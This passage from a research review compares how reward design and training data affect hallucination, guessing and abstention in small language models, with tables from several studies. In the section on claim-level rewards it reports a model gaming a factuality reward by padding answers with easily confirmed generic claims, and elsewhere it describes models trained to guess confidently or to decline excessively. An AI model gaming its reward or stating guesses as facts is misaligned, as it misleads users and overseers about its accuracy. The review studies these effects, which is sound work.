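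Switching reasoning on can have opposite effects on models of the same size, as it did for two models with 14 billion parameters. Qwen3-14B's guess share on SimpleQA fell from 51% to 34%, while HCX SEED 14B's guess share on the translated Korean questions rose from 51% to 99%. The two tests used different questions and prompts, but model size can't explain the contrast.

Results from AA-Omniscience also show that a model can be cautious without reasoning. Artificial Analysis measured a guess share of 25% for Claude 4.5 Haiku with reasoning off. But Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 80% for Qwen3.5 4B, which used more than twice as many tokens as the 27-billion-parameter version to complete the firm's main set of tests. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 comes closest to a comparison of the same model with reasoning on and off. Jackson and colleagues classed it as having high accuracy and a high guess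 share at minimal reasoning effort, and its guess share was still 81% at high effort.

The pairs therefore give little evidence that writing out a chain of thought generally makes small models guess. They don't show whether reasoning training does, because Qwen3-8B, whose guess share was 80% with reasoning off, had already had that training.

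## Training experiments that hold model size fixed

To test the effect of reasoning training, researchers train copies of one model in different ways, which keeps the number of parameters fixed. Switching reasoning off in a trained model is not enough, because it does not undo the training.

### Mathematics training and "I don't know"

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with checkable answers. A right answer earned one point. Every prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, but saying so earned nothing, the same as a wrong answer.

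The researchers then asked questions that have no answer. Two of the three test sets contain mathematics problems with missing, vague or contradictory information. The third, SelfAware, contains factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. After training, all four models declined less often on all three sets. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from declining 30% of the problems in one mathematics set to declining 8%.

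A habit of guessing learned on mathematics can apparently spread to other subjects, a question the theory left open. The models were trained only on mathematics, but the drop also occurred on SelfAware.

Shi and colleagues repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest have an average of 35 7/17. The altered version leaves out "starting from 1", so many sets of numbers fit. The model from the original training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The model trained on unanswerable problems concluded that there was too little information and answered "I don't know".

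The table compares ordinary training with the 10% mixture. The first three result columns show the share of unanswerable questions each model declined, and the last shows its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Model | Altered competition problems | Flawed word problems | SelfAware | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |
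| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |

Changing a tenth of the training problems made the three larger models abstain most of the time instead of almost never, even though wrong answers still lost no points. This result is strong evidence for the training explanation, because the two copies of each model had the same size, the same starting point and almost the same training. It also shows that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems does not have to stop a model from abstaining.

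The evidence is weaker for questions about birthdays and prizes. The wording of a question about where all aliens live shows that it has no answer. A question about an obscure prizewinner is worded just like one about a famous prizewinner, so the model has to detect that it lacks the fact before it can decline. Shi and colleagues did not test answerable factual questions, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100% on SelfAware. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 99%, which is close enough to make this a real concern.

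The training data may have encouraged some excess caution. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and two of the researchers checked a sample and found that only 87% were unanswerable, so the models sometimes earned a point for declining a problem they could have solved. Larger shares of unanswerable problems also did more harm. When they made up half of the training set, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

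### How a three-way reward works

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on factual questions, changing the reward rather than the questions. Both rewards gave +1 for a right answer. The two-way reward gave −1 for everything else, including "I don't know", while the three-way reward gave 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

The training method, group relative policy optimization, has the model attempt each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The table shows this calculation for three invented groups of ten attempts.

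| Attempts | Reward | Right answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 right, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | Two-way | +0.6 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| | Three-way | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 right, 3 abstentions, 6 wrong | Two-way | +1.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| | Three-way | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 right, 3 abstentions, 7 wrong | Two-way | – | 0 | 0 |
| | Three-way | – | +0.7 | −0.3 |

In the second group, the average under the two-way reward is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. The right answer gets 1 − (−0.8) = +1.8, while "I don't know" and wrong answers both get −1 − (−0.8) = −0.2, so training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a false answer. Under the three-way reward, the average is (1 − 6)/10 = −0.5, so "I don't know" gets 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5 and becomes more likely.

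In the third group, the model never finds the right answer, so every attempt gets the same two-way reward and the model learns nothing from it. The three-way reward still moves the model from wrong answers toward abstention. In general, the three-way reward encourages "I don't know" when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group. This matches OpenAI's proposed rule with the required confidence set to 50%.

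Wei, Yang and colleagues tested the models from memory on four sets of questions. These are the averages:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention | Guess share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 78% |
| | Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 100% |
| | Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 79% |
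| | Two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 99% |
| | Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 16% |

The reward for "I don't know" changed Llama's error rate by a factor of three but changed its accuracy much less. The two-way copy of Llama answered 48.5 more questions per 100 than the three-way copy and got 5.7 of them right, so only about 12% of its extra answers were right.

These questions have answers, unlike those in SelfAware, so the results are more relevant to o4-mini. The results show that changing one number in the reward can make an 8-billion-parameter model guess nearly always or fairly rarely.

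### When the model declines too much

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with the same two starting models but trained them on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. They also tried their own reward, which depends on whether any attempt in the group is right. If at least one attempt is right, right answers earn +1, and abstentions and wrong answers both earn −1. If no attempt is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. For the first part of training, they used a two-way reward on half of the questions so that the model would not stop attempting answers too early.

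| Model | Training | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention | Guess share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 90% |
| | Two-way reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 100% |
| | Three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 18% |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | 58% |
| | Two-way reward | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% | 100% |
| | Three-way reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6% |
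| | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 33% |

The two-way reward eliminated abstention in both models, but Llama's error rate fell. Llama had abstained on only 6% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by almost 18 points. Qwen had abstained on a third of the questions, and its error rate rose by more than 18 points. A reward that encourages guessing therefore raises the error rate only if abstention falls by more points than accuracy rises.

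Accuracy improved even though the training scored the models' answers without showing them the right ones. The survey by Hu and colleagues describes similar findings for reasoning problems, where reinforcement learning often makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce on some attempts before training. The same may happen with facts that a model recalls only now and then.

The three-way reward nearly halved Qwen's accuracy. Gao and colleagues call this an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and each of these groups pushes the model toward abstaining. In one run with small batches, Llama soon declined every question. All attempts then earned the same reward, so the model could not learn any more.

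Whether Qwen declined too often depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If each wrong answer cancels out one right answer, the three-way copy scores 11.9 − 5.1 = 6.8 points per 100 questions, and the KARL copy scores 2.1. For Llama, the KARL copy scores higher, 26.0 to 23.4. KARL's rule also discourages abstention on any question the model gets right even once in the group, so it still rewards some guesses that are unlikely to be right.

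Wei, Yang and colleagues report a clearer case of excessive refusal. When they replaced the language model that graded answers during training with a simple automatic rule, the resulting model had an error rate of only 3.6% but, by their scores, answered no questions correctly. By contrast, the commercial gpt-5-thinking-mini abstains far more often than o4-mini with little loss of accuracy.

#### Letting the user set the required confidence

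A fixed penalty for wrong answers trains a model to one level of caution. He, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow a confidence requirement stated in the prompt, as OpenAI had proposed, and penalized wrong answers more heavily when the requirement was higher (*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*). In an earlier attempt by other researchers, the model made things up about equally often whatever confidence the prompt required.

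He and colleagues traced the failure to a step in the usual training method. After subtracting the group's average reward, the method divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group vary. Suppose a group has three abstentions and seven wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, subtracting the average gives +0.7 for abstaining and −0.3 for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 9, it gives +6.3 and −2.7. But the standard deviation is also nine times as large, so after the division both penalties give about +1.5 and −0.7, and the larger penalty has no extra effect.

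A company training a commercial model could penalize false answers heavily and still get almost the same training as with a light penalty. Outsiders therefore could not tell from a published reward rule how strongly training had discouraged guessing unless the company also described its training method.

The training worked without the division. Across eight tests, including mathematics and science, a 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions when the required confidence was 10% and about 49% when it was 90%. The share of its answers that were correct rose from about 68% to 81%.

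The method was much less successful with rare facts. On the cleaned version of SimpleQA, the published scores imply that only about 8% of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers were right, averaged over required confidences from 10% to 90%. It still lost only half as many points as a copy trained with a right-or-wrong reward, mainly because it answered less often. Most errors on this test come from missing knowledge, according to He and colleagues, but that doesn't explain why the model answered instead of declining. A better explanation is that it often couldn't tell that it lacked the fact, as one would expect from Guo and Li's argument about false memories.

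### Rewarding true steps and true claims

Li and Ng tried to reduce hallucination by scoring the reasoning as well as the answer. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions that came with Wikipedia passages. A correct final answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0. For the factual questions, an automatic checker also gave each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 otherwise. Li and Ng added the average to the reward. If a response was good overall but one sentence contradicted the passages, training made that sentence less likely while reinforcing the rest.

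| Starting model | TruthfulQA, untruthful | HaluEval-QA, wrong | HalluQA, untruthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 62% → 42% | 52% → 17% | 61% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B chat | 63% → 46% | 62% → 35% | 68% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 74% → 59% | 63% → 33% | 88% → 58% |

By contrast, models of the same sizes that imitated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had done worse than the chat models on all three tests. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 78% to 86% after the new training, so the training did not weaken its reasoning.

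Some of the improvement may come from training on factual questions rather than from scoring the reasoning. Li and Ng trained a copy of the Qwen base model on the same mixture with a reward for the final answer only, and it did worse on HaluEval-QA. This result supports their method, but on HaluEval-QA a model only has to choose between two answers. They published no abstention rates for the other two tests, so some of the improvement there could come from the models declining to answer more often.

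Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before writing long factual answers. In long answers, a model can show caution by leaving out a doubtful claim, so they scored the claims one by one:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB.

T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that a web search supports. B is 1 if another language model prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weights of detail and overall quality. If an answer makes 20 claims and 10 are supported, the first term is 10/21, or 0.48. Leaving out eight of the unsupported claims raises it to 10/13, or 0.77.

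In the main version, with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1% on average over six tests. Supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0 while unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8, so the model didn't become more accurate just by saying less. On biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 26% to 47%.

This result matters for the training explanation because the finished model, a small reasoning model, makes fewer false claims than the ordinary chat model it came from. Reasoning training can therefore make a model more accurate when the reward includes factual accuracy.

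A model can also learn to exploit such a reward. When asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version said he was an immigration lawyer and then listed facts about immigration law. When the reward counted detail and left out B, 74.5% of claims were supported, but the judge preferred the new answers to the starting model's only 37% of the time. Chen and colleagues used only automatic checks, so the model may also have learned to make claims that are easy to confirm.

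### Whether the effect depends on size

Most of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, but a few experiments varied the size. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly changed when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, but it declined about 90% of unanswerable questions when the share was 30%. Small models may need more practice at abstaining, but this was also the only model specialized in mathematics, so its size may not be the reason.

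Wei, Yang and colleagues applied the three-way reward to models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They tested the models with retrieved documents, so the results are only indirect evidence about memory. The error rate fell from 45% to 22% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 27% to 18% in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the same questions, it fell from 26% to 17% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

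After training, all six models had error rates between 16% and 22%, with no clear relation to size. The two largest models still gave more right answers, with 58% accuracy each, compared with 38% and 49% for the two smallest.

Smaller models may lose more right answers when they learn to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" could greatly reduce wrong answers without much loss in performance, particularly in larger models. This result fits the capacity explanation, because a small model that recalls many facts unreliably has to decline more questions it might have answered correctly. None of these experiments used a model as large as the leading commercial ones, so the size of the effect in those models is uncertain.

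### Teaching a small model more facts

Changing the reward can bring out facts that a model has stored, but it does little to add new ones. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) changed the training text instead. They gave a model a document and prompted it to propose study methods, such as putting events on a timeline, self-quizzing or linking new facts to ones it had already learned. The model then wrote a new text using each method, and the researchers trained it on those texts.

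The first experiment took its training data only from the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 SimpleQA questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered 7% of these questions correctly before this training. Training repeatedly on the articles themselves raised this to 16%. Paraphrases raised it to 26%, generated questions and answers to 48%, and Active Reading to 66%. The original model also scored 66% when given the articles to consult.

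Every method generated text containing nearly all the answers, so the amount of information can't explain the difference. Lin and colleagues think variety explains it, because the Active Reading texts repeated each other less. This agrees with the experiments on invented biographies, in which models stored facts well after seeing them many times in varied wording.

The 66% result shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can store these rare facts. But the training covered only about 0.1% of Wikipedia, chosen because it contained the answers. To test the method without that advantage, Lin and colleagues applied it to all 6 million articles and called the resulting model WikiExpert.

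| Model | Parameters | SimpleQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 7.3% | 29.0% | 64.3% |
| WikiExpert | 8 billion | 23.5% | 31.2% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 17.1% | 41.5% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 24.9% | 40.0% | 82.9% |

WikiExpert answered more SimpleQA questions correctly than a model with 50 times as many parameters, so small models can score higher on this test than they usually do. Their usual low scores reflect how seldom, and in how few forms, ordinary training text presents rare facts, as well as their size. Bojie Li's survey found that newer open models recall no more than older ones of the same size, but WikiExpert suggests that different training could change this.

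The improvement required 8 trillion tokens of training. The model wrote a trillion tokens of study material, about 170,000 for each article. Lin and colleagues mixed this with a trillion tokens of ordinary text and trained on the whole collection four times. The benefit was concentrated on rare facts of the kind found in Wikipedia. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which ask about more common facts, WikiExpert improved by only 2 to 4 points and stayed far behind the large models.

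Size probably still matters when models get the same training. When Lin and colleagues also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the small set of articles, it scored 77%, compared with 66% for the small model. The paper lists 76% for the 70B model before this training, which is probably a misprint, since the larger Llama 3.1 405B scored 17.1% on the full test. Nobody trained the 405B model on those articles, so its score doesn't show how much a model of that size could learn.

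WikiExpert also recalled far less from the articles behind SimpleQA than the model that had studied only those articles. It answered at most 29% of the 3,449 questions correctly, even if all its right answers were among them, compared with 66% for the other model. Limited capacity may be one reason, but WikiExpert also had only about a billion tokens of study material on those articles, while the other model had about 4 billion words.

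An intermediate experiment shows that poor training is easy to mistake for a lack of capacity. When Lin and colleagues added 16 times as many other articles, the model's recall of the original ones dropped sharply. Recall recovered when they made larger adjustments to the parameters at each step and mixed in more ordinary text, even though the model then had more articles to learn than before.

Lin and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the extra facts made the model better at abstaining. If WikiExpert answers every question, its error rate on SimpleQA is still 76.5%. One partly trained version, asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, named Geoffrey Hinton instead of Michio Sugeno. The answer was plausible because Hinton had won the award in a different year and is mentioned in the article the model had studied.
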